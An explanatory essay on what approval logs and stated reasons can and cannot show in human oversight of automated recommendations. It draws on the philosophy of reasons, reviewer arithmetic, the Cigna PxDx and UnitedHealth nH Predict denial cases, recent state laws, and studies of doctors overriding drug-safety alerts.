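# Reasons and Understanding in Human Oversight of AI Recommendations

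## What a record of approval shows and what it leaves out

In human oversight of AI recommendations, an automated system recommends a decision and a person, the reviewer, accepts or rejects it. Researchers often call the reviewer a "human in the loop", which *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) defines as a decision-maker with the discretionary power to override the system's initial recommendation. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use versions of this arrangement, usually assuming that the reviewer will catch the system's mistakes.

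Suppose a loan officer at a bank opens an application. Her screen shows the applicant's income, debts and requested amount, along with a credit score and a recommendation to decline. She leaves any comment box empty and clicks "accept". The bank's software stores the application number, the data behind the score, the score, the recommendation, her user name, her decision and the time. Everything the bank keeps about this decision is its decision record. The record proves that someone using her login accepted the recommendation at, say, 10:42. It does not show what she read before clicking, why she agreed, or whether she knew what went into the score.

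Banks had this problem long before modern AI. OCC (1997), a bulletin from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, dates the first credit scoring models to more than fifty years earlier. The bulletin told bank managers to understand their models thoroughly and to review tracking reports, including how overrides had performed. The risk factors for discrimination in OCC's *Fair Lending*, the office's handbook for its examiners, include a relatively high percentage of score overrides and loan files that do not clearly document the reasons for overrides. Both factors apply only when an officer departs from the score, so an officer who follows it every time triggers neither.

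Yet her record is harder to interpret. She may have worked through each file and reached her own view, which matched the score, or she may have looked only at the score. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible combinations when a person first answers alone and then sees the AI's advice. If the first answer and the advice differ, the final choice shows whether the person relied on the advice. If they agree, nobody can infer reliance. Many workplaces never collect a first answer. They could get one through a judgement-first procedure, which requires reviewers to record their own answer before they see the recommendation.

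Overreliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same definitions and adds that the rate of agreement with an AI does not show when people were correct or how the advice influenced them. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking other evidence, is a common cause of overreliance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, concludes in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

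### Three senses of "reason"

The word "reason" has several senses, which complicates the obvious remedy of asking the officer for hers. Maria Alvarez, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, separates normative reasons, which really favour an action, from motivating reasons, which the person took to favour it and acted on. In one of her examples, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But if ministers back the tax because they hold shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks and expect to profit, the expected profit is the government's motivating reason. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom Alvarez quotes, cautions against treating these as two sorts of thing. He holds that people use a single notion of a reason to answer two questions, whether there was good reason to act and what moved the person who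 did.

A normative reason is more plainly called a justification. Decision records also contain stated reasons, which are whatever the reviewer writes down or picks from a menu. Philosophers do not usually list these as a separate sense of "reason".

The loan officer's motivating reason, the justification for her decision and the reason she records can all differ. Suppose the bank's system has mixed up two customers with the same name, and the officer declines an application because of the wrong person's debts. She has a motivating reason but no justification. Now suppose the applicant really cannot afford the repayments, but the officer declined because she disliked his manner. His inability to repay justifies the decision but did not motivate it. She may still pick "insufficient income" from the menu, and an auditor who compares that entry with the file will find it true and sufficient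 to justify declining. Checking a stated reason against the facts therefore tests whether the decision had support, but cannot establish what motivated the reviewer.

Philosophers also use a third category, the explanatory reason, which accounts for an action without being what the person acted on. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains why he kills her, but he acts on the supposed infidelity itself. Automation bias usually belongs in this category. A tired officer who follows the score out of habit does not treat her habit as a reason to decline the loan. The habit explains why she clicked, but even an honest officer may leave it out of the comment box because she never weighed it.

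Philosophers disagree about whether a host is justified in serving his guests a cake that he doesn't know is poisoned. Perspectivists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, hold that he may be, because what he has reason to do depends on what he knows. Objectivists hold that the facts alone determine whether he is justified. A loan officer who accepts a wrong recommendation from a system with a good history is in the same position as the host. The objectivist sense is the useful one for an auditor who wants to know whether the decision was right, and "justification" is best reserved for that sense. What the officer could have known still matters to anyone deciding whether to blame her. A record that serves both purposes has to preserve what was on her screen at the time and what later turned out to be true.

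### When a reviewer understands a recommendation

For oversight purposes, a reviewer understands a recommendation if she can say what the decision is based on, what would change it and how the recommendation could be wrong. She does not need to know how the model works internally, but getting the answer right is not enough, because she could do that by luck.

The first part of the test bears on responsibility. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine Herbert, a personnel manager whose hiring system recommends excluding April, a Black applicant. The system is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited and Herbert justifiably believes that it is sound, so he follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum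 and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination. They rely on the epistemic condition, under which people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know it under the relevant description. An approval log would record only "application rejected", whether or not Herbert knew that he was discriminating.

A person can know what would change a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. In another version of the case, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the school, and Herbert learns from the system that it would have recommended her if not for the bribe. He still does not know whether the system counted the bribe against April's integrity or merely stopped counting Yale in her favour, and he might accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

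Suppose Herbert had put April among his top three and the system did not. The system may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected that applicants with her otherwise excellent qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Baum and colleagues argue that if Herbert cannot see the system's grounds, he cannot tell which of these he is facing, and his choice is arbitrary either way. He could instead follow whichever of the two, himself or the system, has been right more often. They concede that this sometimes helps, but reply that success in hiring is hard to measure and that the two records may be equally good. A track record also gives only the frequency of errors and not where they fall, a limit they do not press. If the system is right nine times out of ten, its record gives Herbert as much reason to accept the wrong recommendation as the nine right ones.

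### The system's explanation and the reviewer's

A model explanation is an account of why the AI system gave its output, whether or not the system produced that account itself. For a loan application, it might be a list of the factors that lowered the score most. A reviewer's explanation is her account of why she decided as she did. A bank can have an accurate model explanation on file for every application without having a reviewer's explanation for any of them.

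Philosophers disagree about what an explanation of a model should resemble. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the question of whether to pattern it on humans' motivating reasons or their explanatory reasons, given that an AI presumably has no mental states. Baum and colleagues favour motivating reasons, in the thin functional sense of the information that actually contributed to the output. That information is difficult to obtain. They describe a technique called LIME, which builds a simpler model that behaves like the original for similar inputs and then explains the simpler one. The explanation is therefore an approximation, and it can be wrong about the original model.

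*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) presents reason-giving in law mainly as a way to restrain human discretion through social pressure. A person who must give reasons to others has cause to reach a decision she can defend, but a model's printed list of score factors puts nobody under that pressure. Some of the confusion between a person's reasons and a model's comes from how forms are designed. If the bank's software fills the reason box from the system's own list, an auditor who reads "debt too high relative to income" cannot tell whether the officer reached that conclusion or just left the pre-filled text unchanged.

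### Two reviewers with the same log

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 50 at random. On average, she catches 5 errors, misses 95, and overturns 45 correct recommendations. That makes 140 wrong final decisions, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed anything. Reviewer B also rejects 50 recommendations, but all 50 are wrong, so only 50 of the final decisions are wrong.

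| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 5 | 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 95 | 50 |
| Wrong final decisions | 140 | 50 |
| Acceptance rate in the log | 95% | 95% |

The acceptance rate is realistic. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That percentage alone cannot show whether the officers were more like A or B.

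Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule, in which *p* is the share of recommendations that are right and *a* is the share that the reviewer accepts. When *a* is at least as large as *p*, the share of correct final decisions can lie anywhere between *a* + *p* − 1 and 1 + *p* − *a*. With *p* at 0.90 and *a* at 0.95, that is 85% to 95%, or between 50 and 150 wrong decisions in a thousand. B is at the best end and A is close to the worst. The range is far wider in their example of a system that is right 70% of the time and a reviewer who accepts 70% of its recommendations, where final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

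A high enough override rate shows that the reviewer did worse than the system would have done alone. This is always the case when *a* falls below 2*p* − 1, which is 80% for the AI in the example. Only 100 of its recommendations were wrong, so a reviewer who rejects more than 200 must reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones, however well she chooses. Using this rule requires knowing the system's accuracy, which the approval log does not contain.

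A manager also can't tell from the log what to do about a poor reviewer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a real decision-maker with an ideally rational one who accepts the same percentage of recommendations, so any gap between them comes from accepting different ones. A simpler benchmark, a reviewer who can spot every error, is enough here. Limited to 50 rejections, that reviewer would leave 50 errors, so 50 of A's 140 errors come from rejecting too few recommendations and the other 90 from rejecting the wrong ones. All of B's errors come from rejecting too few. If a manager saw 95% approval in both logs and told both reviewers to override twice as often, B's errors might fall to zero, but A's would rise to 180 because A would still be choosing at random.

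If the bank later learned which recommendations had been wrong, it could tell A and B apart from the rejections alone, where A was right 5 times in 50 and B every time. The acceptances would help less, since a random sample of 100 would contain about ten errors for A and five for B, a gap that could easily be luck. However, outcomes are often unavailable. As Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, real decisions reveal the true result only for the option that someone chose. An officer who overrides a "decline" and lends the money will find out whether she was right. If she overrides an "approve", she won't find out, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay.

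The bank could also slip in test cases with known answers. The EDPS describes how airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. B would catch about five of ten planted errors and A probably one or none, if the planted errors resemble real ones.

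Reasons would also help, if someone can check them. If B writes that the file counts the same debt twice, anyone can open the file and check, but an auditor can't check "professional judgement". A, who chose at random, could rarely give a reason that would pass a check. Even with reasons for every rejection, an auditor would learn nothing about the 50 errors that B accepted, which were his only mistakes.

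### What people use the record for

In an audit, someone who did not make the decision examines how the reviewer and the system performed. The auditor mostly wants to know whether the decision was justified, and often does not need to know the reviewer's motives.

Motives and understanding matter more when something has gone wrong and people want to know who should answer for it. Accountability is a duty to explain and defend a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A person is responsible for a decision when it and its results are properly attributed to them, and liability is the legal form of responsibility. Usage varies, and Baum and colleagues use "accountability" in its moral sense of being a fitting target of praise or blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) starts from answerability, the obligation to give one's justifying reasons, and brings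 in blame only if the answer fails. On that view, a log that records a name but no reasons shows whom to ask but doesn't preserve any of the answer. Such a log also makes the reviewer the easiest person to blame. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats and wants investigators to examine the alerts, procedures and tools the reviewer had.

Developers use the record to correct the system. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording work that people share with AI agents, treats an override as a corrected output from which developers can learn, and stores the reviewer's rationale with the change. An optional flag shows whether the reviewer refined the same decision or substituted a different one. Many refinements suggest that the system makes good decisions but words them badly, while many substitutions suggest that the decisions themselves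 are bad. Both readings assume that the reviewer was right, but 45 of Reviewer A's 50 overrides were wrong, and training the system on them would teach it those errors.

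## Health insurance denials signed in seconds

American health insurers keep approval records much like the loan officer's, except that a doctor signs them. Many states require a doctor who works for the insurer, usually called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that medical directors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing these rejections in bulk without opening the patients' files.

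One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. In autumn 2021 his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". Dr Cheryl Dopke, a Cigna medical director, signed the letter.

### How PxDx worked

The system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), used a list of tests and treatments, each matched with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. When a bill arrived, software compared the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If the pair was on the list, Cigna paid automatically. If not, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed the denials electronically in batches. The software followed simple matching rules and did not learn from data or predict anything about the patient.

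According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three doctors issued most of the denials. Dopke rejected 121,000 claims, Richard Capek more than 80,000 and Paul Rossi more than 63,000. One former Cigna doctor described a pace of fifty claims in ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

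PxDx let Cigna deny small claims that it had previously paid without review. A conventional denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and later did. A company presentation described the existing practice as "Pay for all conditions without review" and estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

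### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a July 2023 statement and a longer list of eight points, Cigna describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. The company says the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. The process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, under coverage policies that Cigna publishes. More than 200 diagnosis codes qualify a patient for a vitamin D test.

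Cigna adds that nobody loses care, because the check happens after treatment. It says most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for a rejected claim. The doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with an updated code. Cigna also says that other insurers and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, use similar processes, that savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

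In May 2023, ProPublica answered four complaints Cigna had made about the article. Cigna said the article described refusals to pay as denials of care and claimed that doctors had incentives to deny. ProPublica replied that the article did neither. Cigna also said the article gave the impression that PxDx had saved the company billions and applied to every claim. ProPublica replied that the savings estimate came from Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, and that the article had said PxDx did not cover all claims.

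Cigna is right that PxDx was not artificial intelligence. Its claim that PxDx involved no algorithm is hard to accept, because checking codes against a list is a very simple algorithm. The more important dispute is over whether doctors reviewed the claims. Cigna says its medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match", but Muney told ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

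### What the signature and the timing prove

Dopke's signature proved that Cigna had named a licensed doctor as the person who denied the claim, but not that she had read van Terheyden's file or made a medical judgement about him. The timing data is much stronger evidence on that point. If a proper review takes five minutes, the doctors could have completed at most 1,200 in the 100 hours, or 0.4% of the 300,000 denials. They may have reviewed a few claims carefully, but careful review could not have been their normal practice.

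Timing data cannot prove that a doctor read a file, since she may leave it open for ten minutes while doing something else. A log of which documents she opened would be better evidence. A fast denial may also be correct. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* points out that nobody reported which diagnosis codes van Terheyden's doctor had sent to the laboratory. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether the doctor's office used the wrong code or Cigna's list was too narrow.

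A second Cigna doctor spent more time on his appeal but still upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to document one. Seven months after the blood draw, an outside reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

### When a brief review could be enough

A review as short as 1.2 seconds is adequate when the reviewer has nothing to judge. If the only question is whether a code is on a list, a doctor adds nothing to the software's check, however long the review takes. But whether a particular patient needed a test may depend on facts that the codes leave out.

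Cigna's best defence is that mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, because the rule is public, the patient has already had the treatment, and the doctor's office can resubmit the bill. Under those conditions, an insurer could reasonably let software return a bill for a coding mismatch, as long as it gave that as the reason. Cigna instead told patients, under a doctor's name, that a test was medically unnecessary. Easy correction also helps only the people who ask for it, and Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal a PxDx denial.

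The doctors could have used their 100 hours better by spending 25 of them on 300 randomly chosen files, at five minutes each. If they had found no wrong denials in that sample, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the denials were wrong. But nearly 3,000 of the 300,000 denials could still have been wrong, and a sample would not satisfy a law that requires a doctor to review each case.

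### nH Predict and the length of a stay

The second system, nH Predict, does make predictions. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, and is used for patients who go from hospital to a nursing facility under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the insurance industry's practices, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

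The families of several patients are suing UnitedHealth. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth ended his coverage after about 19 days of rehabilitation because of the algorithm, and that his family paid for his care for nearly a year until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover his care after the denial but denies any liability.

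The most important allegation for human oversight is Potter's report that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If naviHealth applied the target to each patient, its staff could hardly depart from the prediction at all. If it averaged the results over many patients, staff would have to offset a longer stay for one patient with shorter stays for others. Timing data would not reveal this pressure, because an employee could study a file for an hour and still choose the predicted date to avoid discipline.

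A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, told Becker's, a trade publication, that nH Predict is "used as a guide" to inform families and caregivers about the help a patient may need. The spokesperson said the company bases coverage decisions on CMS criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

### Where the lawsuits stand

No court has decided whether UnitedHealth used its nH Predict tool to make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly leaves that question for later. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith, rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court ordered the company to hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions,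 and on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines staff who recommend care, but did not require it to disclose the source code.

The court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company introduced both together, so the rise alone cannot show how much nH Predict contributed.

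In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families argue that members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums were meant to buy a claims review that nH Predict replaced. By this argument, members lost money even if a denial was medically correct. On 1 September 2026, the Minnesota court let UnitedHealth add the defence that members cannot sue over rates that a regulator has accepted. No judge had yet certified a class, which the families need to sue on behalf of other members. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, but in its September ruling the court told the parties to propose new dates.

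Cigna customers sued in California in July 2023, alleging that PxDx broke plan terms that promised a decision by a medical director. Like the Minnesota suit, theirs is against the company, not the doctors who signed. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found in Cigna's favour that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter listing the codes and the policy applied, and no such letters existed for the three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. The court could use the letters to establish whether PxDx had handled a claim, but they could not show what a doctor did during the process.

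The order also dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits, according to Cigna's answer to the complaint (2025). Claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continued. By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties asked to move the deadline for asking the court to certify a class to 29 October 2026, with trial set for 30 November 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

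### What appeals can show

Critics of both companies cite how often patients win appeals. The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, which social media posts have presented as the AI's "90% error rate". But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. By those figures, fewer than two in every thousand patients won an appeal.

If a share *s* of denials goes to appeal and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between *s* × *r* and 1 − *s* × (1 − *r*). It equals the lower figure if every unappealed denial was right and the upper figure if every one was wrong. This range is valid only if the appeals were decided correctly.

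| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (ProPublica) | about 20% | about 80% | 16% to 96% |
| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 (Potter) | about 12% | over 80% | about 10% to 98% |
| nH Predict, as alleged (Potter) | about 0.2% | about 90% | 0.2% to almost 100% |

The first two rows concern requests for approval before treatment, so they are weak evidence about PxDx, which checked bills afterwards. Nobody has published a reversal rate for PxDx. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which would make the true error rate lower than the reversal rate. However, some people with strong cases will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than go to the trouble of appealing.

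An appeal can also succeed because the patient sent new evidence, in which case the first reviewer may have decided correctly on the evidence she had. A failed appeal does not prove that the denial was right, as van Terheyden's first appeal shows. A high reversal rate is a good reason to check a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, because the overall error rate can't be estimated without one.

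### New laws on who may deny a claim

California already required a licensed physician or other competent health professional to make medical denials, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that law. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The wording is broad enough to cover a system like PxDx whether or not it counts as AI. The law also forbids tools from basing their determinations solely on data about groups of patients, and lets state regulators inspect the tools.

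Texas followed in 2025 with SB 815, which bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated decision system to make a denial, in whole or in part. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and forbids the director from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

State laws like these generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. In February 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. A doctor's signature would not show whether an insurer had complied. None of these rules sets a minimum review time, so a regulator who suspects that doctors are signing unread files would still need timing data or a log of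 the documents the doctors opened.

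## Drug-safety alerts and the reasons doctors give for overriding them

Cigna's doctors could sign a denial without giving any reason of their own. But for more than two decades, many hospital prescribing systems have required doctors to pick or type a reason before overriding a drug-safety alert. Researchers have counted millions of these entries and checked several hundred against patients' charts, so hospitals have the largest body of evidence on what people write when they have to justify a decision.

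### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software compares it with the patient's other medicines, allergies and test results. If the order matches a rule, the software shows a warning, usually with a recommendation to cancel or change the order. Most of these systems are rule-based, like Cigna's PxDx. For example, a warning about sildenafil (Viagra) and nitroglycerin appears because someone listed the pair as a combination that can make blood pressure fall sharply.

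*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with about 5,000 drug-interaction rules, used in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. If an interaction could kill the patient, the doctor must stop one of the drugs before she can continue. If it is likely to cause serious injury, she must either cancel the order or give a reason for overriding the alert. Warnings about milder interactions appear on the screen without interrupting her.

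Unlike the loan officer, the doctor enters her own decision before she sees the recommendation. The log should therefore show when an alert changed her mind, but it can be wrong. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) studied 20 frequently overridden alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. Many doctors deleted an order after a warning, then prescribed the same drug to the same patient within 48 hours. The log recorded 182 of the sampled alerts as accepted, but the study's figures imply that doctors had actually overridden at least 155 of them.

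### Four million overrides in Riyadh

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined alerts at two Saudi hospitals from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 alerts, or 95.2%. Each override brought up a menu of reasons, followed by a box for free text.

| Entry | Overrides | Share |
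|---|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| No override reason selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Physician addressed | 125,788 | 3.0% |
| All other entries, including free text | 115,705 | 2.7% |

The menu option "Physician approved override" only repeats what the log already showed. The other options are little better, because none of them records a fact about the patient, such as that she has taken both drugs before.

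Doctors entered free text for 13,461 overrides, or 0.3%. In 9,158 of these entries (68%), they typed meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The paper puts the remainder at 4,376, although subtracting gives 4,303. Whichever figure is wrong, doctors typed something intelligible for about one override in a thousand. Some of those entries only cited authority, such as "allowed by doctor". In a more informative one, the doctor explained that a patient was struggling with refills due on different dates and so had received all the prescriptions that day.

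Most of the overrides nevertheless seem to have been sound. Two assessors read the charts behind 307 of them and judged 244 (79%) appropriate. Their sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of all alerts. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to about 87%, but this estimate is based on only 37 duplicate-drug cases. Many duplicate warnings were probably trivial. For example, a doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin has to combine tablets of different strengths, which the software may flag as duplicates.

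The assessors approved only 23 of 37 overrides of one type of allergy alert and 16 of 37 of another. An auditor could not have identified the overrides that the assessors rejected from the stated reasons, because "physician approved override" could describe dismissing an alert about a harmless pair of warfarin tablets or ignoring an allergy.

### Promises to monitor

Doctors give more specific reasons when the menu lists clinical options. In the Harvard-affiliated practices, doctors could say that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, that the patient had already tolerated the combination, or that they had no reasonable alternative. They could also choose "other" and explain. Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides, eight by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. The most common choice was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. Doctors chose "other"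 98 times but typed an explanation only 18 times.

When a doctor overrides an alert and promises to monitor the patient, an auditor can check whether the doctor ordered the tests. Slight and colleagues set a deadline for each test, such as three days for methotrexate and two weeks for digoxin, and searched the charts for the order. They checked only the 338 overrides that had been judged appropriate in an initial screening.

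| Reason chosen | Overrides checked | What the chart showed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | Monitoring done in 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | Dose adjusted or managed in 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Enough time on both drugs in 63 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | A possible reason in 70 (88%) |

Doctors' statements about the past were more reliable than their promises to monitor patients. In 78 of the 121 cases, the chart showed no sign that anyone was watching for harm, though a drug combination may be acceptable only because someone is. A missing test does not prove that the doctor was insincere, since she may have forgotten or changed the plan.

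In 47 of the 80 cases where doctors chose "other" and wrote nothing, the patient had previously received both drugs together. The doctors could have cited this as a reason, so a blank box is poor evidence that a decision lacked justification. But the chart cannot show whether the doctor had the earlier prescription in mind, just as a true entry in a loan file cannot show the officer's motive.

Slight and colleagues judged the other 158 overrides (32%) inappropriate. The dangers included sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to too much of the chemical messenger serotonin. The published counts imply that every override passed the initial screening if the doctor had chosen "already tolerated" from the menu, or "other" without explanation. A doctor could therefore avoid an "inappropriate" rating by choosing "other" without explaining why, so the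 true number may be higher than 158.

Other studies report similar reasons. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that "will monitor" accounted for 33% of overrides at another hospital, and free-text reasons for 0.6%.

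Across the reviewed studies, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The share of interaction-warning overrides that assessors considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, partly because assessors judged them differently. Slight's study and another by one of its co-authors, Karen Nanji, cover the same three years and report the same override rate for interaction warnings, about 60%. Slight's team judged 68% of those overrides appropriate, while Nanji's judged 12% appropriate. Differences in sampling and criteria probably explain much of the gap.

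Assessors can often judge whether a doctor responded appropriately to an alert without a stated reason. The Seoul system never collected reasons, yet Park and colleagues could judge the response in 376 of 382 cases by reading the records. They found 92.4% of the responses appropriate, largely because only 7.3% of the alerts were relevant to the patient. However, the assessors often disagreed before agreeing on a joint answer. Their initial agreement scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for the Riyadh assessors. A specific reason from the doctor might have settled some of those disagreements.

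### A kidney alert that appeared too early

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, report on a more recent design, tested in a randomised trial at 15 American primary care clinics. The alert recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, and to close it she had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it.

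Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 661 of those cases (89%) they chose an option that promised later action: repeating the blood pressure measurement, reviewing the chart, talking to the patient or ordering a different dose. Samal and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors had read and understood the recommendation. This is generous, because a doctor can click "will review chart" without reading anything. Many doctors had not yet spoken to the patient (one wrote "Never met him yet"), so promising later action may also have been the honest answer at that moment.

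Some of the 98 free-text comments were far more useful than the menu choices. "Angioedema to ACE!" meant that the patient had suffered a dangerous swelling after taking the type of drug that the alert recommended. "Not PCP" meant that the alert had reached someone other than the patient's primary care doctor. One doctor typed only "x". Others avoided giving a reason by choosing "remind me next visit", which doctors did 182 times, in some cases over several visits for the same patient.

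The override rate also understated the alerts' influence. Doctors who saw the alerts ordered the recommended treatment in 49.9% of cases, against 34.6% for a comparison group who did not see them. Some doctors apparently dismissed an alert and followed its advice later. Accepting an alert did not require a reason, so the log was little help with mistaken acceptances. In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed a medication order by accident, and the error was discovered because the patient reported it.

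### Justifications that colleagues can read

The best evidence that reasons can change decisions comes from an antibiotic trial that Meeker, Linder and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2016. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other respiratory infections that the drugs cannot help. The researchers randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles to receive up to three interventions for 18 months. One of the interventions was "accountable justification".

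The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes an alert that appeared when a doctor ordered an antibiotic and entered a diagnosis that did not call for one. The alert summarised the relevant guideline. To continue, the doctor had to write her reason in her own words rather than choose one from a menu. The alert told her that her answer would go into the patient's medical record, where other clinicians could see it. If she wrote nothing, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" would appear there instead. If she cancelled the order, nothing would appear.

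Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control practices, which received only education about the guidelines. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, reports that accountable justification reduced it by an additional 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). A smaller pilot had found no significant effect, but its margin of error was wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

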